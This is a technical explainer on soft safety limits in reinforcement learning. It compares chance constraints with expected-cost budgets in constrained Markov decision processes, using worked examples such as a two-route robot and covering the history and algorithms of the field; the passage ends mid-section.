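# Chance constraints and cost budgets in reinforcement learning: two ways to state soft safety limits

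## Soft safety constraints and two ways to state them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do to earn that reward. The constraint is hard if no violation is allowed, and soft if violations are allowed up to a stated probability or a stated amount.

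Designers state soft limits in two main ways. A chance constraint caps the probability of a bad event. For example, a delivery robot may hit something on at most one trip in a thousand. A cost budget caps accumulated unsafe behaviour, such as by allowing the robot to be in a crowded corridor for at most ten seconds per trip, on average. Both forms come from the operations research of the 1950s and 1960s, and engineers now apply them to robots, buildings and language models. They often permit the same behaviour, so it is easy to overlook the cases where they differ.

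### States, policies, returns and costs

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent observes the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state. Under the Markov property, the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. For a wheeled robot, the state might be its position and speed, the action a command to the motors, and the reward a point for each parcel delivered.

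A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. A random policy gives a probability to every action in every state. An episode, or trajectory, is one complete run from start to finish, and its return is the total reward. Some authors discount the return by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps into the episode by γ^t, with γ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. One policy produces many different episodes because the starting state, the environment and often the policy itself are random. The standard aim is therefore to maximise the expected return, which is the average over all these episodes.

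This set-up does not record danger, so researchers in safe reinforcement learning add a cost signal, a non-negative number that marks unsafe behaviour at each step and is kept separate from the reward. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated training environments, a robot crosses a cluttered floor to do a task and incurs a cost whenever it runs into the clutter. The sum of these costs over an episode is the episode cost, written C below.

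A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a Markov decision process with one or more cost signals and a budget for each. A policy that satisfies the constraints is feasible, and the agent should find the feasible policy with the highest expected return. Ray, Achiam and Amodei's Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called the CMDP the de facto standard for describing which policies are acceptable.

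### Hard, soft and probabilistic

Whether to tolerate violations depends on their consequences. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single failure is catastrophic, such as a collision in autonomous driving or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. Hard constraints need an accurate model of the system and make the agent cautious. The review finds soft constraints suitable in simulation, for limits that express a preference, and for violations the system can recover from, such as briefly going a little too fast.

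In optimisation, "soft" has a narrower meaning. The solver may violate a soft constraint by any amount, but the objective includes a penalty that grows with the violation. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in this sense for a controller that heats and cools buildings. The hard version considers only actions that a model predicts will keep every zone within its comfort band, while the soft version considers all actions and penalises each degree outside the band.

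Robotics surveys tend to treat probabilistic constraints as a separate class. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, rank safety requirements by the strength of the guarantee. Hard constraints, which hold at every step, rank highest, followed by probabilistic constraints, which hold with at least a stated probability. The lowest level, where the designer only encourages safety, contains both the penalties of the optimisation texts and the limit on expected total cost. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes probabilistic constraints as a middle ground between soft and hard. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with the same three classes, places most safe reinforcement learning research in the soft class. One practical reason it gives for the appeal of this class is that the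 agent learns about safety from experience, so nobody has to supply a model of the environment.

Chance constraints and cost budgets are both soft in the wider sense of being tolerant up to a stated level. A limit's place in the robotics ranking also doesn't determine how strict it is. Suppose an accident always has a cost of 5 and everything else has a cost of 0. A budget of 0.01 on expected cost then caps the accident probability at 0.002, while a chance constraint with a tolerance of 0.3 allows accidents in up to 30% of episodes.

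### Three formulas

Write E for the average over episodes, P for probability, d for the budget and δ (delta) for the tolerated probability. The expected-cost constraint, the normal form in a CMDP, is

E[C] ≤ d

Here the budget limits the average cost across episodes, so a single episode can exceed it. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this form is popular because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so the methods that estimate and improve one also work for the other.

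A chance constraint on entering an unsafe state needs a set U of such states and no cost signal:

P(sₜ is in U at some step t) ≤ δ

where sₜ is the state at step t. Roboticists often find this the natural way to put a requirement. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of keeping the probability of a collision during an episode below a prescribed level. The words "at some step" matter. Brunke and colleagues write their probabilistic constraint for each step separately, which is a much weaker demand on a long episode. If every step is safe with probability 0.99 and the steps are independent, an episode of 100 steps is safe throughout with a probability of only about 0.37.

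The remaining form is a chance constraint on the total cost:

P(C > d) ≤ δ

Under a chance constraint, all but a fraction δ of individual episodes must stay within the budget. In *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a version of this constraint for a controller that runs a household's heat pump and charges its electric car. They write that an expected-cost constraint "masks tail risk", and the people in the house judge the controller by its worst days. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) states the same requirement as a minimum probability of staying within the budget, which replaces δ with 1 − δ and reverses the inequality.

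With δ = 0, the last formula becomes a hard budget for every episode. Some limits that sound like averages actually have to hold in every episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) illustrates cumulative constraints with an electric car whose energy use must stay below its battery charge until it reaches a charging station. A car that met this limit only on average would run out of charge on some trips.

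If each step in U costs 1 and every other step costs nothing, then C exceeds zero exactly when the agent has entered U, so the constraint on unsafe states is the constraint on total cost with d = 0. Expected cost also bounds the violation probability. By Boole's inequality, the probability of entering U at some step is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in U at that step, which equals the expected number of steps in U. As Wachi and colleagues show, a policy that is in U for at most δ steps on average therefore satisfies the chance constraint. A policy that satisfies the chance constraint may still average more than δ steps in U, because a rare visit may last a long time. Mestres and colleagues also note that a suitable expected-cost limit can imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

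### The two-route robot

A small example shows how much the two forms can differ. A robot repeats the same trip and can take one of two routes. The slow route has a return of 6 and a cost of 0. The fast route has a return of 10, but with probability 0.2 the robot slides into an unsafe area and spends five steps there, each with a cost of 1. The mean cost of the fast route is therefore 0.2 × 5 = 1.

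If the robot takes the fast route with probability p, its expected return is 6(1 − p) + 10p = 6 + 4p, its mean cost is p, and its probability of entering the unsafe area is 0.2p. A budget of 0.5 on expected cost allows p up to 0.5, which gives an expected return of 8. A chance constraint with δ = 0.1 on entering the unsafe area sets the same limit on p. At p = 0.5, the policy meets the cost budget only on average, since one episode in ten has a cost of 5, ten times the budget, and the rest have a cost of 0.

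The two constraints agree only because of the numbers chosen. If a slide lasted fifty steps, the mean cost would rise to 10p and the budget would cut p to 0.05, while the chance constraint would still allow 0.5 because it limits the probability of a slide, whatever its length. Using the bound from Boole's inequality also lowers the return here. With the original five-step slides, enforcing δ = 0.1 by holding the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.1 would give p = 0.1 and a return of 6.4, while the chance constraint itself allows a return of 8.

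Now add a bumpy route that always costs exactly 1, and let it return 10 like the fast one.

| Route | Return | Episode cost | Mean cost | Probability that cost exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 6 | always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 10 | 5 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bumpy | 10 | always 1 | 1 | 0 |

An expected-cost constraint cannot separate the bumpy route from the fast one, whatever the budget. A chance constraint on total cost above 2 can: the violation probability is 0 on the bumpy route and 0.2 on the fast one. The result depends on the threshold, however. Lower it from 2 to 0.5, and the bumpy route violates the limit on every trip while the fast route still does so on one trip in five. If the cost stands for wear on the wheels, which adds up from trip to trip, the average is probably the right thing to limit and the two routes really are equally good. If five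 steps in the unsafe area can injure someone and one step cannot, the average hides what matters. (Conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes, is a further option that takes account of how bad those episodes are.)

An advantage of a chance constraint is that its tolerance is a frequency, which *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) describes as a unit that a decision maker can set. But if the decision maker sets the tolerance too low, there may be no strategy that satisfies the constraint. In one of the paper's comparisons, with a budget of 2, no strategy qualified until the tolerance reached 0.13. The two-route robot can always fall back on the slow route, but real problems may not have a similar option.

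### Why not one blended reward?

Instead of using a constraint, a designer could subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. OpenAI's announcement of Safety Gym illustrates the difficulty with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed, a high enough fare makes reckless driving profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it.

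The right penalty is hard to choose in advance because, as Ray and colleagues argue, no formula that can be checked before training turns a desired level of safety into the right trade-off. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may produce an agent that learns nothing. Trial and error takes a lot of computation, since each trial is a full training run. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a search over penalty weights needed seven training runs to make a neural network use only half of its parameters.

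A penalty weight that works for one building may also fail for another. Chen and colleagues found a weight that outperformed the hard constraint by 0.2% on their 30 training scenarios. The same weight did 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on 48 unseen buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. It did worse because the energy needed to keep people comfortable differs with the building and the climate, whereas the comfort band needed no retuning.

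Sometimes no weighted sum of reward and cost singles out the best policy that meets the constraint. Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives a two-state example. An agent that starts on the left may stay there, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns 1 in reward but −1 on a second signal. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both. The second signal must average at least zero, and only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.8, its best policy is to move right from there a quarter of the time, for an average reward of 0.4. The only feasible policy that does not randomise never moves, and earns 0.2. A problem with a single reward always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, so no weighted sum of the two signals can make the randomised policy the only optimal one. The two-route robot has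 the same difficulty, because under any fixed weight on cost, either one route is always better or both score the same.

A blended reward is sometimes the better choice. Ramirez and colleagues make an exception for soft preferences and goals that are one objective among several. A constraint can be wasteful in such cases. When Chen and colleagues rescored their runs as if comfort were worth a hundredth of its original weight, a penalty beat the hard constraint by 28%. A separate limit is also only as good as its cost signal. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. They reply that a robot can use the same cost function for not striking people whatever it is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help in assembling another.

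The remaining argument for a budget is that it makes developers easier to hold accountable. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can relax a safety requirement by lowering a penalty weight and calling it routine tuning, and the model's users may never learn what level the model was supposed to meet. Raising a budget from 0.5 to 0.8 visibly changes a stated number, and anyone with the cost records can check whether the agent stays within it.

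## Cost budgets in operations research, 1960s to 1999

The constrained Markov decision process comes from operations research, the applied mathematics of running warehouses, queues and production lines. Around 1960, several researchers found that linear programming could solve an ordinary Markov decision process. A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities, subject to equations and inequalities on other weighted sums of them. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, credits d'Epenoux with the version for discounted reward, and De Ghellinck and Manne with versions for reward averaged over a long run. In 1962 Cyrus Derman of Columbia University showed in *On Sequential Decisions and Markov Chains* that linear programmes give the optimal rules for several problems of controlling a system with finitely many states.

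A limit on cost adds just one inequality to such a programme. Kallenberg dates the study of constrained problems to a chapter of Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*, and gives the example of a stock manager who minimises total cost while keeping shortages below a given number. At that point the method for long-run averages covered only systems that settle into a single group of states under every deterministic policy, which excluded, for example, a machine that can end up permanently in either of two conditions. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) removed this restriction with Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, which splits a large linear programme into smaller ones.

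Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, had in mind computers and communication networks, whose operators might want to limit how often the system crashes. They weighted the cost by a Lagrange multiplier and solved a series of unconstrained problems. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* combined the linear programmes and the multipliers in one theory and extended it to infinitely many states. It remains the usual reference, and Wachi and colleagues cite it for both the model and the multiplier methods.

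### The occupancy measure and the linear programme

Action probabilities are awkward unknowns because they multiply. If a robot takes a risky turning with probability p, and then a second one with probability q, the second turning adds pq times its cost to the average. A change of variable removes the product. The occupancy measure records, for each state s and action a, the expected number of times the agent is in s and chooses a, with later visits discounted:

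x(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

The sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. (Some authors multiply it by 1 − γ, so that the entries add up to 1.) If a visit to the pair (s, a) earns a reward r(s, a) and incurs a cost c(s, a), then

expected return = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

expected cost = Σ x(s, a) c(s, a)

where both sums run over all pairs and the cost has the same discount as the reward. Expected cost is therefore linear in x: it is a weighted sum of the entries, and the weights do not depend on the policy. The reason is that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when what happens at one step depends heavily on what happened before.

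Not every table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure, because an agent can only be in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there. The flow constraints express this. For every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s, P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′, and the sum on the right runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The whole problem is then:

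- maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)
- subject to the flow constraint for every state s,
- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d,
- and x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

Each further budget adds one inequality. The solution also gives the policy. In state s, the agent chooses action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, a′) over all actions a′. In states it never visits, it can take any action. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that this policy has occupancy measure x. It also proves that any policy, even one that uses the whole history of the episode, has the same occupancy measure as some policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing from memory. With n states and k actions in each, the programme has nk unknowns and, for a single budget, n + 1 constraints, not counting the requirement that every x(s, a) be non-negative. Linear programmes can be solved in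 polynomial time, so the problem is tractable if the transition probabilities are known.

The two-route robot needs no discounting, because every trip ends. The unknowns at the start are x(slow) and x(fast), which must add up to 1 under the flow constraint. The fast route has a mean cost of 1, so the expected cost is x(fast). The programme maximises 6x(slow) + 10x(fast) subject to x(fast) ≤ 0.5. The solution is 0.5 for each route, which is the same policy as in the previous section and has an expected return of 8.

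### Why the best policy may have to randomise

The two-state example in the previous section showed that, under a budget, every deterministic policy (one that never randomises) can be worse than the best policy. The only deterministic policy within the two-route robot's budget is the slow route, which returns 6 instead of 8. In other problems the loss can equal the full difference between the best and worst policies.

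The amount of randomisation depends on the number of budgets. The feasible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, and a linear objective always reaches its maximum at some corner. At a corner, x has at most as many non-zero entries as there are constraints, not counting the requirement that x be non-negative. Without a budget, there is one flow constraint per state. Each state that the agent visits needs at least one non-zero entry, so at a corner it has exactly one, and the policy is deterministic. Adding m budgets allows up to m more non-zero entries, and so up to m extra actions across all states.

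*Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* extends this count to problems with countably infinite states. For long-run averages, *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* proves that an agent needs to randomise in at most m states, provided that every deterministic policy settles into a single group of states. A robot with one budget and a thousand junctions on its map therefore needs to randomise at one junction at most. The same paper shows that, with a single constraint, a fixed rotation can replace randomisation. The two-route robot could alternate between the routes and still average a cost of 0.5 over many trips, but it would have to remember which route it took last.

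With long-run averages, however, an optimal policy may have to depend on the time as well as on chance. In one of Kallenberg's examples, the system earns 1 at each step in a state B, which it can never leave, and nothing elsewhere. It may spend at most half its time in B, averaged over all runs. In 7/16 of the runs, the system starts in B or the agent can send it there at once. The other 9/16 start in a state C, where the agent can wait or move to B. If the agent moves with the same probability at every step, however small, every run eventually ends in B, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, the average is only 7/16. An optimal policy moves with probability 1/9 at the first step and never afterwards, which brings the average to exactly one half. Discounted problems always have an optimal policy that ignores the time.

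Many designers would still prefer a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* mentions websites and self-driving cars, where a random decision is hard to explain or take responsibility for. But ruling out randomisation makes the computation much harder. Even finding out whether a feasible deterministic policy exists is NP-hard, so there is no known polynomial-time algorithm for it. The proof starts from a map of N points joined by one-way streets. Each point becomes a state, each street becomes an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves the starting point. If it returns every N steps, its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᴺ), and two constraints, an upper and a lower bound, can force exactly that total. A deterministic policy that satisfies both must visit every point once before it returns. Deciding whether a map allows such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem,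 a standard NP-hard problem.

### The Lagrangian and Slater's condition

Write R(π) for the expected return of a policy π and K(π) for its expected cost. The Lagrangian subtracts a price λ for every unit of cost above the budget:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(K(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimise L. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R(π). If it exceeds the budget, the opponent can drive L towards minus infinity by raising λ without limit. A designer who maximises L against this opponent is therefore solving the original constrained problem.

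If the opponent must instead fix λ first, the term λd no longer depends on the policy, and the remaining problem is an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc. For each λ, the best value of this process plus λd is an upper bound on the constrained optimum, because L is at least R(π) for every feasible policy π. With finitely many states and actions, the lowest of these bounds equals the constrained optimum, by the duality theorem of linear programming. Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, proves the same equality for limits on total cost under suitable conditions.

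Beutler and Ross give a simple test for a solution. Suppose that at some price λ a policy f earns the highest penalised reward and has an expected cost of exactly d. For any other feasible policy u,

R(f) − λd ≥ R(u) − λK(u)

and so R(f) ≥ R(u) + λ(d − K(u)) ≥ R(u), which makes f optimal. To find such a policy, one can raise the price gradually, since the expected cost of the best penalised policy never goes up as λ does. Often the cost jumps from above the budget to below it at one particular price. Two deterministic policies then tie at that price, and a biased coin between them brings the cost to d. Beutler and Ross toss the coin afresh at every step, and they warn that the resulting state frequencies are not simply the weighted average of those of the two policies. A suitable bias always exists, but one has to solve for it.

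The method needs the right price to be finite, and Slater's condition guarantees this. It requires at least one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the budget. Call that policy g, its slack s = d − K(g), and the constrained optimum V. At the optimal price λ*, no policy can have a Lagrangian above V, so R(g) + λ*s ≤ V and

λ* ≤ (V − R(g)) / s

For the two-route robot, the slow route has a return of 6 and a slack of 0.5, so the Lagrange multiplier is at most (8 − 6)/0.5 = 4.

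If no policy has a cost strictly below the budget, the multiplier λ needed to enforce the budget can be infinite. Beutler and Ross allow a continuous range of actions and note that their method then fails in some problems. For example, suppose a robot chooses a speed v between 0 and 1, with a return of v, a cost of v² and a budget of 0. Only standing still is feasible. For any λ of at least ½, the penalised reward v − λv² is highest at v = 1/(2λ), which is above 0, so no finite multiplier stops the robot. This cannot happen with finitely many states and actions, because the problem is then a linear programme, and a linear programme that has a solution also has finite multipliers.

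### The multiplier of the two-route robot

Let p again be the probability of the fast route. With a return of 6 + 4p, a mean cost of p and a budget of 0.5, the Lagrangian is

L = 6 + 4p − λ(p − 0.5) = 6 + 0.5λ + (4 − λ)p

The sign of 4 − λ determines the robot's best response.

| Price λ | Best p | Expected return | Mean cost | Highest L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
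| 4 | any | 6 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 9 |

The lowest bound is 8, at λ = 4, and it matches the optimum from the linear programme. The multiplier is also the rate at which the best return rises with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the best return by 0.4, and the same rate applies until the budget reaches 1, after which raising it further has no effect. A designer who is unsure of the budget can use this rate to judge whether to loosen it slightly.

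The penalised robot always takes the fast route and uses twice its budget when the penalty λ is below 4, but always takes the slow route and gives up 2 units of return when λ is above 4. At exactly 4, both routes score equally well, so even the correct penalty does not lead the robot to p = 0.5. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, every strategy does equally well on average, but only the even mixture leaves the opponent no way to profit from a change. Similarly, p = 0.5 is the only response to λ = 4 that gives the opponent no reason to change the penalty. If p were 0.7, a higher penalty would lower L, and if p were 0.3, a lower one would. Methods that adjust the penalty while a neural network learns the policy face this problem, and some swing back and forth between the two extremes.

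### What the theory assumes

The transition probabilities are coefficients in the flow constraints, so solving the linear programme requires knowing them. A reinforcement learning agent usually has only its own experience. The basic theory also assumes a finite state space, and a practical computation needs a fairly small one. A robot whose state is six numbers, each rounded to one of 100 levels, has 10¹² states. Altman's book covers infinite state spaces and approximates them with finite ones, but the finite programmes may still be very large.

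The reward and the costs must also share a discount factor so that a single occupancy measure can be used to calculate them all. According to *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that checking feasibility is NP-hard when many constraints each have their own discount factor.

For safety, the most important assumption is that the limit applies only to the average, so an agent can offset dangerous episodes with safe ones. In the two-state example from the previous section, an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.8 may move right from there a quarter of the time. If it started on the left with probability 0.6, it could move right two thirds of the time, and with probability 0.5 or less it could always do so. The allowance grows because the agent starts more often on the right, where its episodes are safer than the limit requires, even though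 the left state and the consequences of moving are the same in each case.

A limit on averages can also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, under which the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that the only optimal policy may violate this principle. The two-route robot has a similar problem. Once the coin flip has put it on the fast route, its expected cost is 1, and an operator who then applied the budget of 0.5 afresh would have to take it off that route. According to the 1996 paper, the conflict disappears when the limit applies to each individual run. A softer alternative is to limit the fraction of runs that exceed the budget, but Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that the probability of exceeding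 it depends on whole trajectories and is not linear in the occupancy measure.

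## Limits on the probability of violation, 1959 to 2015

Planners began to cap the probability of failure in the 1950s. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds were scheduling heating oil for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to make and store the oil before it knew how cold the winter would be. As Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972), they first modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. The resulting plans guarded against an opponent who knows the company's intentions and always does its worst, which is not how weather behaves. The company's policy was to meet all demand, but it had already failed to do so several times, so the planners wanted to express the policy as a rule that holds "almost all, but not all, the time".

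Charnes and Cooper's 1959 paper *Chance-Constrained Programming* gave a general method for planning under chance constraints, which must hold with at least a given probability. Some chance constraints can be rewritten as ordinary inequalities, which Charnes and Cooper call deterministic equivalents in their 1963 paper *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*. For example, if a depot must meet demand with a probability of at least 0.95, its stock must be at least the 95th percentile of demand. The planner also chooses what information each decision may depend on. A zero-order rule fixes every delivery in advance, while other rules let each delivery depend on the demand observed so far, much as a reinforcement learning policy bases each action on observations.

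A chance constraint limits the probability of a shortage, regardless of the shortage's size or the cost of correcting it. Stochastic programming with recourse includes that cost by modeling a second decision, which the planner makes once demand is known. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* compares the two methods and calls the chance-constrained one "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The objection is strong for heating oil, since a company can price an emergency purchase, but weaker for an accident that injures people, because there may be no agreed price to put into the model.

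### Individual and joint constraints

Suppose the company has ten depots and sets an individual chance constraint on each, so that each may run short in at most 5% of winters. A joint chance constraint instead limits the probability that at least one depot runs short. The individual constraints allow every depot to run short in exactly 5% of winters, and the probability that at least one does is then 5% if they all run short in the same winters, about 40% if they are independent, and 50% if no two run short in the same winter.

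In reinforcement learning, time steps replace depots, and a limit can apply to each step or to the whole trajectory. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that a limit on the whole trajectory is usually more meaningful when the task has an end. When the task has no end, engineers often limit each step separately because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

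The joint probability depends on how often violations at different steps occur in the same episode. Suppose an agent is in an unsafe state with probability 0.1 at each of two steps. If the same episodes are unsafe at both steps, 10% of episodes contain a violation, but if no episode is unsafe at both, 20% do. The expected number of unsafe steps per episode is 0.2 in both cases.

This is a problem for dynamic programming, the standard way to compute an optimal policy, which works backwards from the last step and chooses each action from the current state alone. Under a joint chance constraint, the best action also depends on whether the episode has already been unsafe, because a second violation doesn't affect the constraint. Schmid and colleagues make dynamic programming usable again by adding a yes-or-no record of past violations to the state. They also warn that the optimal policy may be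 "controversial", because it may choose actions that are likely to violate safety when every safe action does poorly on the objective.

### Why the feasible set is generally not convex

A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. If a set is not convex, an optimiser that improves a solution in small steps can get stuck far from the best one. Suppose a storm hits either the north or the south each winter, with equal probability. The depot there then needs ten loads of oil, and the other needs none. The company accepts a shortage in up to half of all winters. A plan with ten loads in the north and none in the south meets this limit, and so does the reverse. The plan halfway between them, with five loads at each depot, leads to a shortage every winter, so the set of plans that meet the limit is not convex.

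Miller and Wagner's 1965 paper *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* shows that when the amounts required are random, the joint constraint is not convex for many probability distributions, although taking logarithms makes it convex for an important class. Nemirovski and Shapiro's 2006 paper *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* describes a wide family of convex cases, based on distributions whose density has a concave logarithm, such as the normal distribution.

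Even a convex problem may be intractable, because the optimiser also has to compute the violation probability. Estimating it by simulation is slow when the tolerance is small. One alternative is to draw many random outcomes and require the plan to satisfy the constraints in all of them. For a problem with 200 variables and a tolerance of 1%, a general formula that Nemirovski and Shapiro quote gives a sample size of 285,063 to be 99% sure that the plan satisfies the chance constraint.

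Randomisation removes part of the difficulty. If the company tosses a coin once to choose between the two extreme plans, its shortage probability is the average of the two plans' probabilities, so it still meets the limit. Schmid and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for their problem can mix two deterministic policies in this way. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a broad class of constraints that includes chance constraints. The algorithm matches the best return but may exceed the limit by a small chosen amount. McMahan also proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can give a better guarantee unless P = NP.

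### Learning the risk from experience

Dolgov and Durfee (2003), in *Approximating Optimal Policies for Agents with Limited Execution Resources*, limited the probability that an agent uses more of a resource than it has, as when a plane runs out of fuel in midair. Their method needs a known model, but the one Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) presented in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* does not. Geibel and Wysotzki defined risk as the probability that an episode reaches an error state, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. The return in that example measures the plant's yield, and they thought it inappropriate to include a penalty for explosions in the return when lives are at stake.

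In their model an error state ends the episode. The agent incurs a cost of 1 as it leaves the error state for a final resting state, and no other cost. The total cost C is therefore 1 if the episode reaches an error state and 0 otherwise, so

E[C] = 1 × P(error) + 0 × P(no error) = P(error)

The chance constraint is then exactly an expected-cost constraint with a budget of δ, provided that the cost has no discount.

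The algorithm looks for a policy that maximises ξV − ρ, where V is the expected return, ρ is the risk and ξ is a weight of zero or more. This is the Lagrangian method with the weight on the other term, so ξ corresponds to 1/λ. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps one estimate Q(s, a) of the return and another, F(s, a), of the risk. After a step to state s′ with reward r and cost c, it updates both:

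Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η (r + γ Q(s′, a*))

F(s, a) ← (1 − η) F(s, a) + η (c + F(s′, a*))

Here η is the learning rate and a* is the action in s′ with the highest value of ξQ − F. The search for the weight has three steps:

1. Start with ξ = 0 and learn a policy with the lowest possible risk. If its risk is above δ, the constraint cannot be met.
2. Raise ξ slightly and continue learning from the current estimates until the policy settles.
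3. Repeat until the risk exceeds δ, and keep a policy from before that point.

Geibel and Wysotzki consider only deterministic policies, for efficiency and to keep the agent predictable. In the two-route robot example, if a slide counts as an error, the slow route scores 6ξ and the fast route 10ξ − 0.2. The fast route scores higher when ξ is above 0.05, but switching to it raises the risk from 0 straight to 0.2. Because this exceeds the limit δ = 0.1, the algorithm keeps the slow route.

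Geibel and Wysotzki's main test was to control a tank that feeds a distillation column. The inflow is random, and at each of 16 time steps the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates. The outflow should stay close to 0.8, while the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75 throughout. Li and colleagues had solved this problem in 2002 with a method that assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. Geibel and Wysotzki trained each of their controllers ten times and tested every resulting policy on 1,000 runs. The table gives the total squared deviation from the desired outflow, so lower is better.

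| Controller | Violations allowed in 20% of runs | Violations allowed in 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0123 | 0.0484 |
| Learned, reacts to the tank level | 0.0076 | 0.0200 |
| Learned, outflows fixed in advance | 0.0104 | 0.0622 |

The best controller had the advantage of observing the tank level during the run. When both methods had to fix the outflows in advance, learning did better at the 20% limit and worse at the 10% limit. Learning had the benefit of needing neither linear dynamics nor normal distributions. A harder version also limited the concentrations of two substances in the tank and gave the concentrations in the inflow a non-normal distribution. The lowest risk the algorithm reached in this version was 0.062, so it could not have met a 5% limit.

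The same task shows why the variance of the return is a poor substitute for the risk. A controller that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the best possible return in every run, so the variance is zero, but it ignores the tank level. When Geibel and Wysotzki tried an algorithm that penalises variable returns, it produced this policy however strong they made the penalty.

The method has no advance guarantee of performance when neural networks estimate the return and the risk. It may also oscillate between policies if the return is discounted and the risk is not. Discounting the risk too prevents this but underestimates the probability of an error. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raises the more basic objection that the agent has to reach error states repeatedly to learn how likely they are. Repeated errors are acceptable in a simulated tank but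 not in a real chemical plant.

### Adding up the risk of each step

Space agencies state some requirements as probabilities. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity entered the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct each rover's course by checking whether its probability of landing safely was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. A signal from Mars can take longer to reach Earth than a rover takes to land, so Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2015), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, wanted spacecraft to manage such risks on board.

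They replaced the joint chance constraint with a limit on the sum of the risks at each step. Let Iₜ be 1 if the state at step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let N be the sum of all Iₜ in an episode. A bad episode has at least one unsafe step, so N is at least 1, and in a good episode N is 0. Taking the average over all episodes gives the union bound, another name for Boole's inequality:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[N] = Σₜ P(sₜ is unsafe)

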